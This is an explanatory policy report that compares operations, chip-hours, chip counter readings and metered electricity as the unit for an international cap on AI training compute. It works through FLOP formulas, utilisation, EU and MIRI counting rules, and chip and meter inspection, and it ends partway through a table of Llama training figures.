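# Chip-hours, operations or energy: the unit for an international limit on AI training compute

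## The four quantities and how they convert into one another

Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to build an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For leading models, it grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so lawmakers in the European Union and California have used training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. Some researchers want an international agreement that forbids training with more than a fixed amount of compute, but no such treaty is in force.

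Anyone drafting an international limit on AI training compute must choose among four quantities: arithmetic operations, calculated from the model's design and its training data; hours of chip use; readings from counters inside the chips; and metered electricity. For a single training run, all four describe the same event, and simple arithmetic converts one into another. But every conversion needs an extra number, which the developer, the chip's manufacturer or an inspector has to supply.

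### Training runs, chips and operations

These models are neural networks, large mathematical functions that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A network's behavior depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a large language model has billions of them. Before training they are random, so the output is gibberish. In a training run, the developer feeds in text split into short units called tokens (a common word is usually one token, a rare word several). The network predicts each next token, and software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a usable model. Developers call the long first stage, on general text, pre-training, and follow it with shorter stages such as fine-tuning on chosen examples.

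Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions. Developers run it on AI chips, which are processors built mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks, and a large run uses thousands of them for weeks or months. The H100, which the American company NVIDIA released in 2022, is the usual standard for comparing these chips. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, whatever it computes.

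A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP is a count of these operations, and FLOP/s is a speed, the number performed per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the count to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's speed to the car's speed. A chip's advertised peak is then like the car's top speed, which doesn't show how far the car has gone. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both the count and the speed, which makes them easy to confuse. Here FLOP always means the total count.

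### What a unit has to do in an agreement

The limit needs a unit, and so does the report from the declarant, the state or company that accounts for its own training. Inspectors, who check that report for the other parties, need something they can measure. These three quantities can differ, as they did under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons of explosive yield. Monitors abroad recorded seismic waves and had to infer the yield from them.

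The fullest draft of an AI treaty similarly uses one quantity for the limit and another for inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets its limit in FLOP. MIRI is an American non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. Before any sizeable training run, a party to the agreement would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. It would also file a register of its chips, with their type, number, location and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would check the chips and how the owner is using them.

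*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes an even less direct way to measure FLOP. In one of its options, called compute accounting, instruments such as power meters estimate how much computing a data centre has done, and inspectors check that the declared work adds up to that total. This requires a forecast of how efficiently a given cluster should run a given piece of training and how much power it should draw, which the paper lists as an open research problem.

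### The two standard formulas

A developer can estimate operations from the hardware or from the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain both methods, and companies that fall under the EU's AI Act may use either. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak which the chips achieved on average. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

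In one of the Commission's worked examples, the developer of a language model with a billion parameters had published a figure of 370,000 hours on H100 chips. To convert these hours into operations, the Commission used a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and its own guess of 50% utilisation, and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the same hours would give 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The second formula needs no hardware data at all:

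C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the network processes in training, so a text it reads three times counts three times. In another of the Commission's examples, 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with only 600 million parameters gives a higher figure, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

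The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To make a prediction (the forward pass), the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. To work out the corrections (the backward pass), it needs two more multiply-and-add steps. One calculates how the prediction error depends on the parameter, so that the software can adjust it. The other calculates how the error depends on the incoming value, so that the calculation can continue into the preceding layer of the network. These two steps add four operations, for a total of six. Adjusting the parameters takes a little more computation, but the formula ignores it because it happens only once for each large batch of tokens.

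The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. The derivation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), the Commission's reference for the formula, implies that this adds about 8% for a 70-billion-parameter model of ordinary proportions trained on 8,000-token passages. It would more than double the total at 128,000 tokens.

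Using the wrong value for P can cause a larger error. The formula suits dense networks, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models instead route each token through a small part of the network, so P must be the number of parameters used per token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With P set to 37 billion and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues quote for the model. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure eighteen times as large.

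### Two meanings of utilisation

No large training run reaches the chips' peak speed, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. How far it falls short depends on which operations one counts, and engineers use two measures. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model needs:

MFU = 6 × P × D ÷ (N × L × H)

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) has the same denominator, but its numerator includes every operation the chips performed, even repeated ones. The backward pass requires intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips calculate them again. Google reported an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8% for the 2022 training run of its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM.

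Using one measure instead of the other would have changed PaLM's computed total by a quarter. The European Commission lets developers leave such recomputation out of their totals, so MFU is the U that fits its rules. The total also depends on which other operations are counted, such as those used to generate artificial training data.

### A reference run in all four quantities

For a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, the second formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion, or about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A declarant needs to know the number of parameters and training tokens for this calculation, but not which hardware was used.

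Converting operations into chip-hours requires the chip's peak speed and the MFU. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s when it multiplies 16-bit numbers (it runs faster with shorter ones). An MFU of 40% is realistic, because Meta reported 38 to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 of these chips. At 40%, each chip performs 396 trillion useful operations a second, and the run takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds. That is about 707,000 H100-hours, or about a month on a thousand chips.

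Counters are circuits in the chip that record events, such as clock cycles in which the arithmetic units are working. With suitable counters, an inspector could estimate the operations the chips performed, which is the numerator of the HFU. If the developer stores every intermediate result, the estimate should match the calculated 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass to save memory, they perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of the six in the formula. The counters would then indicate 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and both this figure and the calculated one would be correct. The HFU would be 53%, while the MFU would stay at 40%.

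Converting chip-hours to electricity requires a figure for power. NVIDIA rates its DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. That is 1.28 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the server's processors, memory and fans. Adding 10% for cooling and losses in the building brings this to 1.4 kilowatts. Over 707,000 chip-hours, that comes to 990 megawatt-hours, or roughly one gigawatt-hour. A real run would probably use less, because the server figure is a rated maximum.

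| Quantity | Reference run | Assumption added | Effect of a different assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated operations | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | Dense network, short passages | 1.1 × 10^24 with 8,000-token passages |
| Chip-hours | 707,000 H100-hours | 990 trillion FLOP/s peak, 40% MFU | 566,000 at 50% MFU; 943,000 at 30% |
| Counter readings | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP performed | No repeated operations | 1.3 × 10^24 if the chips repeat every forward pass |
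| Metered electricity | 990 MWh | 1.4 kW per installed chip | 707 MWh at 1.0 kW |

A declarant can start at the top of this table, with facts about the model, but an inspector with an electricity meter starts at the bottom, and the uncertainties multiply on the way up. Suppose the meter shows 990 megawatt-hours. The inspector knows that the chips were H100s working on 16-bit numbers, but can only place the power draw between 1.0 and 1.4 kilowatts per chip and the MFU between 30 and 50%. The training run could then have used anywhere from 0.76 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a difference of more than a factor of two. Even this range assumes that the site did nothing but train this one model and that nobody tried to deceive the inspector.

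### Units in existing rules and drafts

Legislators have so far chosen operations as the unit. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first such threshold, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order had also set a threshold for computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total. About 100,000 H100s have a combined theoretical peak of that speed, and at 40% utilisation they would complete the reference run in seven hours.

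California kept the figure of 10^26. Its law SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, applies it to the combined compute of the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have added a test that the compute cost more than $100 million. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties unless the provider can show otherwise. The European Commission also treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission accepts compute estimates within 30% of the true value. Companies may use the hardware formula, so they can keep their records in chip-hours and convert them to FLOP at the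 end.

The American bills of 2026 mostly measure compute in operations. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that later substantial modifications count towards the total. The AI company Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to a post by the investor David Sacks that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks objects that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline, and its sponsors' announcement of 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), contains no compute threshold.

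Under all these laws and bills, developers of models above the threshold have duties such as reporting or testing. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above a much lower threshold, 10^24 FLOP, which the reference run exceeds by less than 1%. The draft would also require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit operations, which they call "relatively easy to define and measure".

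They support this limit with a second one on computing speed, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,840 (990 multiplied by the 16 bits of each number). Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, so that an illegal run on unmonitored chips would take impracticably long. They estimate that 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 FLOP, but this assumes full peak speed; at 40% utilisation it takes 18 days. The reference run would occupy the same 16 chips for five years.

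## The case for operations calculated from the model and its data

Most people who draft compute rules favour operations, because the count is the best early guide to a model's abilities and because a developer can calculate it from its plans. Heim (2024) set out this argument for regulators in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, gave a fuller version in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The treaty drafters at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adapted their reasons for favouring operations from that study, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

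The three endorsements are therefore not independent, and they also have different purposes. Heim wants a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, so if a harmless model crosses it, the developer faces an unnecessary evaluation. MIRI wants to forbid training above the threshold, which requires a much better proxy.

### Operations as a proxy for capability

The main evidence comes from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between training compute and performance. Erben and colleagues cite a collection of 231 language models in which larger training runs produced better predictions of the next token. The link to practical abilities is weaker. They write that compute helps to predict a model's average score over many tasks but is an unreliable guide to any single task. This is a problem for a treaty meant to guard against particular abilities, such as doing AI research without human help.

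Chip-hours and electricity are less directly related to what a model learns than operations are. The reference run would take more chip-hours on a badly run cluster and fewer on faster chips, but it would produce the same model. For this reason, Heim objects to a clause in the EU's AI Act that lets the Commission adjust its threshold for "increased hardware efficiency". Better chips make 10^25 operations cheaper without changing what a developer can achieve with that many operations.

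Heim also considers the operation count hard to game. A developer can lower it only by training less, which produces a weaker model if the training method stays the same. By contrast, a developer can make a model do badly on a regulator's test without much effect on its real abilities.

The proxy works best for pre-training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that the effect of compute spent later, in post-training or while the model is in use, is much less certain. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data (training data generated by other models). The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 45% to 68%, and the fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the original training. Small models improved this way still seem less flexible across subjects than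 larger ones.

The MIRI draft separately caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, including for models made before the agreement. This would stop some of these gains, but an improvement that uses 2% of the compute of a 10^24-FLOP run needs only 2 × 10^22 FLOP, well under the cap.

Models can also become more capable by computing for longer when they answer a question. Erben and colleagues deliberately exclude this computing from their count because it takes place after the developer has released the model. A limit on training operations can't capture it, however those operations are counted.

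### Estimates before training, and cost

A treaty that requires advance approval needs a compute figure before training starts. The European Commission chose operations partly because they combine the numbers of parameters and training examples, both of which a developer plans, into one figure. According to Erben and colleagues, developers have a rough parameter count three to twelve months before training and settle the final configuration between two weeks and a few days before the start. An authority could then refuse a run that would exceed the limit, and an honest developer is less likely to exceed it by accident than it would be under a limit on capability.

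Developers can forecast chip-hours too, but they have to guess the utilisation, which hardware faults can change during a long run. To forecast electricity use, they also have to guess the power draw. Counter readings are available only after the chips have run.

The number of operations in a training run also tracks its cost. Heim estimates that ten times as many operations cost about ten times as much, so a well-chosen threshold spares small companies and universities. At his assumed rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, the reference run would cost about $1.3 million, close to MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for a run at its limit of 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $7 million.

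Lawmakers could limit spending directly, and Erben and colleagues consider this feasible. But the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so the limit would need constant correction. The parties would also have to agree on whether salaries and failed experiments count toward the cost of a model.

Heim and MIRI add that outsiders can verify compute, but this is mainly an advantage of hardware records. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without learning anything about the model. An inspector checking a count calculated from the design needs to know the architecture and the size of the training data, and Erben and colleagues note that developers may treat both as trade secrets.

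### What belongs in the count

Scher and colleagues call operations relatively easy to define, but MIRI, in a separate explanation of its thresholds, mentions "technical ambiguities in FLOP accounting" that still need work. The multiplication is simple, but deciding which computing belongs to a given model is hard, because developers now use other models to write training data, grade answers and teach smaller models.

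The European Commission's 2025 guidelines contain the most detailed official answer. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission's download page still offers the July 2025 version of the guidelines.

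The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues, whose study doesn't represent the Commission's position, propose a narrower test. Under their test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
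|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Include, unless the data are public | Exclude if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating samples that the developer then discards | Include, if the data set is not public | Exclude if the data are reusable |
| Recomputing activations (intermediate results) to save memory | Exclude | No separate rule; the 6 × P × D formula omits it |
| Reward models, which grade answers during training | Exclude their training | Include running them; include their training only if they and the main model train each other |
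| Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one | Exclude the larger model's training | Exclude the larger model's training, but include running it |
| Merging the parameters of several models | Include the training behind the merged parameters | Count a shared base once, then add each model's separate training |
| Building a new model out of existing ones | Include the training of the existing parameters | Count only the largest of the existing models |
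| Abandoned experiments | Exclude | Exclude |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an association of leading AI developers, excludes abandoned experiments from the count. These experiments teach researchers something, but no parameter of the final model comes from them. The brief also excludes recomputed activations, because repeating the operations adds nothing to the model's abilities. The association's members have an interest in low counts, but their argument on this point is sound.

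The sharpest disagreement is over whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The Commission had little choice but to count it, because the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts.

The effect on the total can be large. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, because it needs only a forward pass, while training on it takes six. If a developer keeps one generated token in ten, each kept token takes twenty operations per parameter to generate. If a tenth of the tokens in the reference run were produced this way by a model that also had 70 billion parameters, the Commission's rule would give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the run, and Erben and colleagues' rule would give 1.0 × 10^24.

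Erben and colleagues have practical reasons for leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data. An auditor can hardly tell which texts in a data set came from a model, let alone which model. The share of rejected samples varies between projects, so there is no standard amount of compute per sample. If this compute counted, a company that bought a data set would also have a lower count than one that generated the same data itself. The Commission similarly exempts public synthetic data, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Oddly, a developer could then lower its count by publishing its data set.

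The rules for combining models can differ by even more. Erben and colleagues imagine a developer joining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one larger network. The Commission counts all the models' training, which gives 10^26 FLOP before any further training. Erben and colleagues would count 10^25, arguing that joining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. They admit that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and say that regulators should reconsider if that happens. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter than the JRC study. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains them further together, the Forum counts the result as one model, "with all the resulting computation".

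Even under the Commission's guidelines, one model can have two totals. Developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating parameters when deciding whether a model is general-purpose, for which the threshold is 10^23 FLOP. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, they use the cumulative count, which includes compute used to generate private synthetic data. A treaty with several thresholds, like MIRI's, would have to specify whether the same definition of training compute applies to all of them.

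The sources also disagree on how exact a count should be. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out details of minor techniques that together make up less than 20%, while the Commission tolerates an error of 30%. Such margins matter little when a threshold only sorts models by order of magnitude, but they matter more for a ban at exactly 10^24 FLOP.

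Some exclusions that suit a reporting law would weaken a ban. When a model is distilled from a larger one, both European approaches leave the larger model's training out of the new model's count. Under the EU's rules, the larger model has its own count and duties. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models that exceeded 10^24 FLOP before the agreement. If the treaty copied the European exclusion, a developer could pass on some of those models' abilities to a new model whose declared count was far below the limit. The parties would need a separate rule on distillation to prevent this.

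### Sparse models, reinforcement learning and search

In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, each token uses only some of the parameters, and Erben and colleagues count only those. The Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but apply that version of the formula only to dense models. For other models, a developer has to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

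Using all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would overstate its training operations eighteenfold, putting the model at six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk instead of a third of it. A treaty could prevent this mistake with one sentence specifying which parameters to count.

Training that freezes part of a model needs a similar correction. Erben and colleagues count four operations for a frozen parameter instead of six, because the software skips the two that would calculate how to change it.

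Operations are harder to calculate for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training material. In a typical version, the model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. If the software trains on every answer, writing the answers takes two operations per parameter per token and the updates take six, so writing accounts for a quarter of the total. Writing takes more operations than the updates when the model writes more than three tokens for each one used in training. Running a reward model of the same size over every answer would add another two operations per parameter per token.

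A formula that multiplies 6 × P by the number of tokens used in updates would leave out the operations the model performs when it writes answers during training, which are sometimes most of the total. Erben and colleagues count these operations when the model's own output determines what it trains on next. The Commission's general rule also covers them because they contribute to the model's capabilities. Writing answers usually accounts for a larger share of chip-hours than of operations, because the model must finish one token before it starts the next, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

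Few developers publish how much compute they spend on post-training. For DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% of the total. If the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3 are the other 80%, post-training took about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the total was 4.1 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues give a similar total for DeepSeek-R1, roughly 4 × 10^24. The post-training alone would be about eight times MIRI's separate cap. Erben and colleagues say they would not have expected such a large share a year earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to later models.

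Post-training can also take very little computing. The American research institute AllenAI used direct preference optimisation on its open model Tülu 405B, training it on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that the computing they would count for this stage came to 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training. The model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

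The same case shows a weakness in their test. The model itself wrote some of the answers in those pairs, yet Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to write them, because a developer could store the answers and train another model on them. In reinforcement learning, they include the compute used to write very similar answers. A developer with an incentive to keep its count low could try to generate answers in advance so that this compute is excluded.

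The largest gap appears in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through many possible continuations, and the result became a training example that taught the network to suggest the better moves directly. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, and training on the move took 10^11. They call this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but the ratio of their figures is 540.

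Under a rule that counted only parameter updates, a developer could use a training budget of 10^24 FLOP and then spend another 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP on search that wouldn't count. Erben and colleagues include the search because its value depended on the network's state at the time. Reinforcement learning shares AlphaGo Zero's basic pattern of using compute to find good answers and then training on them, although AlphaGo Zero played only Go and current language models don't train in quite the same way.

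### Algorithmic progress

A fixed number of operations produces a more capable model every year, because researchers keep finding better training methods and data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and adds that more recent data suggest a much faster decline. Even at the slower rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used. MIRI expects its agreement to take one to two years to come into force.

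The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, and that small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the EU can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. This is a good answer for the AI Act, but an equivalent power in a treaty would bring back the problem that compute limits are supposed to avoid, because an authority would have to recognise a dangerous model after someone had trained it.

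The objection counts against any fixed cap on training resources, but it gives no reason to prefer chip-hours or energy to operations. On the same hardware, a method that needs a third of the operations also needs roughly a third of the chip-hours and electricity. Limits in those units would therefore weaken just as fast, and they would weaken further with each generation of better chips.

To deal with the drift, Heim and his co-authors in the JRC study recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that it always picks out the ten to twenty most advanced models. This makes sense for a regulator with limited staff, but it would defeat the purpose of a ban, because the permitted level of capability would rise as the industry advanced.

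To hold capability constant, a treaty would have to lower its limit over time. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. Shortly after the fourth year, the cap would reach MIRI's lower threshold of 10^22, below which developers can train without approval. Nobody could set such a schedule with confidence. Erben and colleagues note that measuring algorithmic progress at the largest scale is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

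MIRI's answer is to restrict the research itself. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, monitors would probably use a list of permitted algorithms that predate the agreement, and treat the use of anything newer as a violation. MIRI describes the remaining risk as a gamble that the algorithms and data available at the start are not good enough to produce superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP, and that any secret research afterwards will not make it possible with 10^22. Inspectors would have to examine the training code to apply such a list, and that code would also give them most of what they need to check the operation count.

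## The case for chip-hours

Inspectors could check a limit in chip-hours without reading the code behind a country's most valuable models, which few governments would want foreigners to do. They would only have to establish how many AI chips a developer used and for how long. Chips are discrete objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them, and time is simple to measure. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives the most training computation that could have taken place, whatever the developer declares.

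No published draft agreement appears to write its limit in chip-hours. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, names FLOP, FLOP/s and TPP as units for a threshold. The closest thing to a proposal is *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which describes a design for monitoring AI chips. The design could enforce limits on the total chip-hours used to train a model, but the paper's own threshold is in FLOP. Anyone arguing for chip-hours as the legal unit therefore has to rely on arguments that researchers made about inspection.

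### Counting the chips

In Shavit's design, inspectors check a random sample of chips against the owner's register. Manufacturers often burn a serial number into each chip, and an inspector can read it both electronically and on the chip itself. A match shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. Owners who don't want inspectors in the building could send the sampled chips to a neutral site, since most chips sit in servers that are easy to remove.

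Sampling works well on a list of separate objects. If 2% of the entries in a chip register were false, a random sample of 114 entries would have a 90% chance of including at least one false entry, however long the register was. Sampling can't reveal chips that the owner never registered, and these would undermine a limit in any unit. Inspectors would therefore also have to trace chips from the factory onwards. Shavit considers this practical because so few companies make advanced chips, but concedes that governments may be unable to locate some of the hundreds of thousands already sold.

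### Counting the hours

Baker and colleagues call chip-hours a fairly coarse metric with "various physical correlates", and conclude that many ways of counting them may work. A running chip draws power, gives off heat and exchanges data with other chips, so inspectors don't have to rely on a single instrument.

Their main suggestion is an electricity meter on the power distribution unit that feeds each server. Video cameras and tamper-evident packaging, which shows damage if someone opens it, would protect the meters. To count chip-hours, a meter only has to show whether the server was running, which is much easier than inferring how much arithmetic it did. The meter can't show how many of a server's chips were working, so the safe rule for an eight-chip server is to count all eight.

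An owner could try to bypass the meter when powering servers. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and compare the readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. They also borrow two practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors would read the meters' logs on the premises while the owner watched, and the owner could examine a random sample of the meters for unauthorised functions. Nobody has yet built the whole system, and the paper lists suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures as unfinished work.

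The chip-hour is the standard billing unit for rented chips, so cloud companies' invoices already provide a second record of chip-hours, kept by someone other than the declarant. According to Erben and colleagues, these records give only an upper bound on a customer's training, because the customer may have used some of the hours for other work. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

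Erben and colleagues recommend hardware records as the main way to measure training compute under the AI Act, even though the Act's threshold is in operations. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips in use and the total running time rather than ask for a log from every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes.

### One count for every training method

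Chip-hours also avoid most disputes about which operations count toward a model's training. AlphaGo Zero's search used chip time, as do the answers that a language model writes during reinforcement learning and the samples that its developer throws away, so an hour count includes all of them. The drafters wouldn't need a formula for each new training method, and a developer couldn't lower its total by inventing a method that no formula covered.

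But a count that includes everything makes exceptions hard to apply. If a treaty exempted abandoned experiments, for example, the developer would have to run them on separate machines so that inspectors could subtract their hours. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exclude specific techniques. An hour count also misses work on machines the developer doesn't control, such as when it pays for training data written by another company's model.

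### Which hours count

A treaty could count the hours for which a chip is installed, powered or busy, and these totals can differ a good deal. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s, but the run used at most 16,384 of them, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Counting every installed chip would have raised the total by about half, even if the other chips stood idle or worked on something else.

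Installed hours are the easiest to check, because an inspector needs only the register and a calendar. However, they measure how much computing an owner could have done, and they penalise companies for keeping spare chips, which large training runs need. Faulty chips caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions Meta had during 54 days of training, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72.

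Busy hours track the work done most closely, but "busy" needs a definition. Chips in a large run often wait for one another, and Meta found that the power draw of tens of thousands of chips could drop at the same moment while they waited for data or for a copy of the model to be saved. Inspectors would need very frequent readings from each chip to exclude such pauses. Powered hours are a reasonable compromise, because a server meter can measure them and owners can switch off idle chips they don't want counted.

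Broken chips hardly affect the total. If each of the 148 faulty chips in Meta's run had been out of service for a week, the run would have lost about 25,000 of its 21 million chip-hours. An exemption for broken chips would still be risky, because an owner could report working chips as broken. Falsely reporting 2 per cent of 16,384 chips would free 328, enough to complete the reference run in 90 days. Chips reported as broken should therefore be unpowered and under seal, or removed from the building.

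Current tools can't measure how much of a chip each job uses when two jobs share it. The simplest rule is to count the whole hour toward the training run. Erben and colleagues, who note the measurement problem, think such sharing is rare in the largest runs because the jobs would compete for memory, so the rule should add little to honest developers' totals.

Inference, or running a finished model, is a much bigger problem. The same chips can be used to train a model, answer users' questions or simulate the climate, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell training from unrelated scientific computing. A fleet of 16,384 chips uses the reference run's 707,000 chip-hours every 43 hours, so a cap on all chip-hours at a site would shut down any large AI service. To cap only training hours, inspectors would have to know which hours were spent on training.

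Using separate machines for training and inference would help, and the industry already does this to some extent. Training needs large centralised clusters, whereas companies can spread inference over smaller sites. Reinforcement learning weakens this division because the model generates text as part of its training. The alternative is compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as an operator showing that its verified activities leave too little computing for a violation. Inspectors would then need to know something about the work, so chip-hours would lose part of their main advantage.

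### What published hours imply

Meta is one of the few developers to publish both hours and operations for a large model. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), a technical summary of the whole Llama 3.1 family, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. That is 78 days on 16,384 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s each, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Meta's paper gives a training total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 35%.

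Meta's paper reports 38 to 43%, but the two figures are compatible. Meta's percentages describe how fast the chips worked while training was running, and the published hours probably include restarts and other lost time. Meta says only that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time. Erben and colleagues also cite a fuller count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the operations that relate tokens to one another and raises the implied utilisation to 37%. Lost time could account for the rest of the gap.

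The same arithmetic gives much lower figures for Meta's smaller models. In the table below, the operations figure for the largest model is Meta's own, and the others come from the 6 × P × D formula, with 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 9 trillion for Llama 3.2.

| Model | H100-hours | Operations (FLOP) | Implied utilisation | FLOP if one assumes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% | 5.5 × 10^25 |
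| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 25% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14% | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 460,000 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 11% | 8.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 370,000 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 5% | 6.6 × 10^23 |

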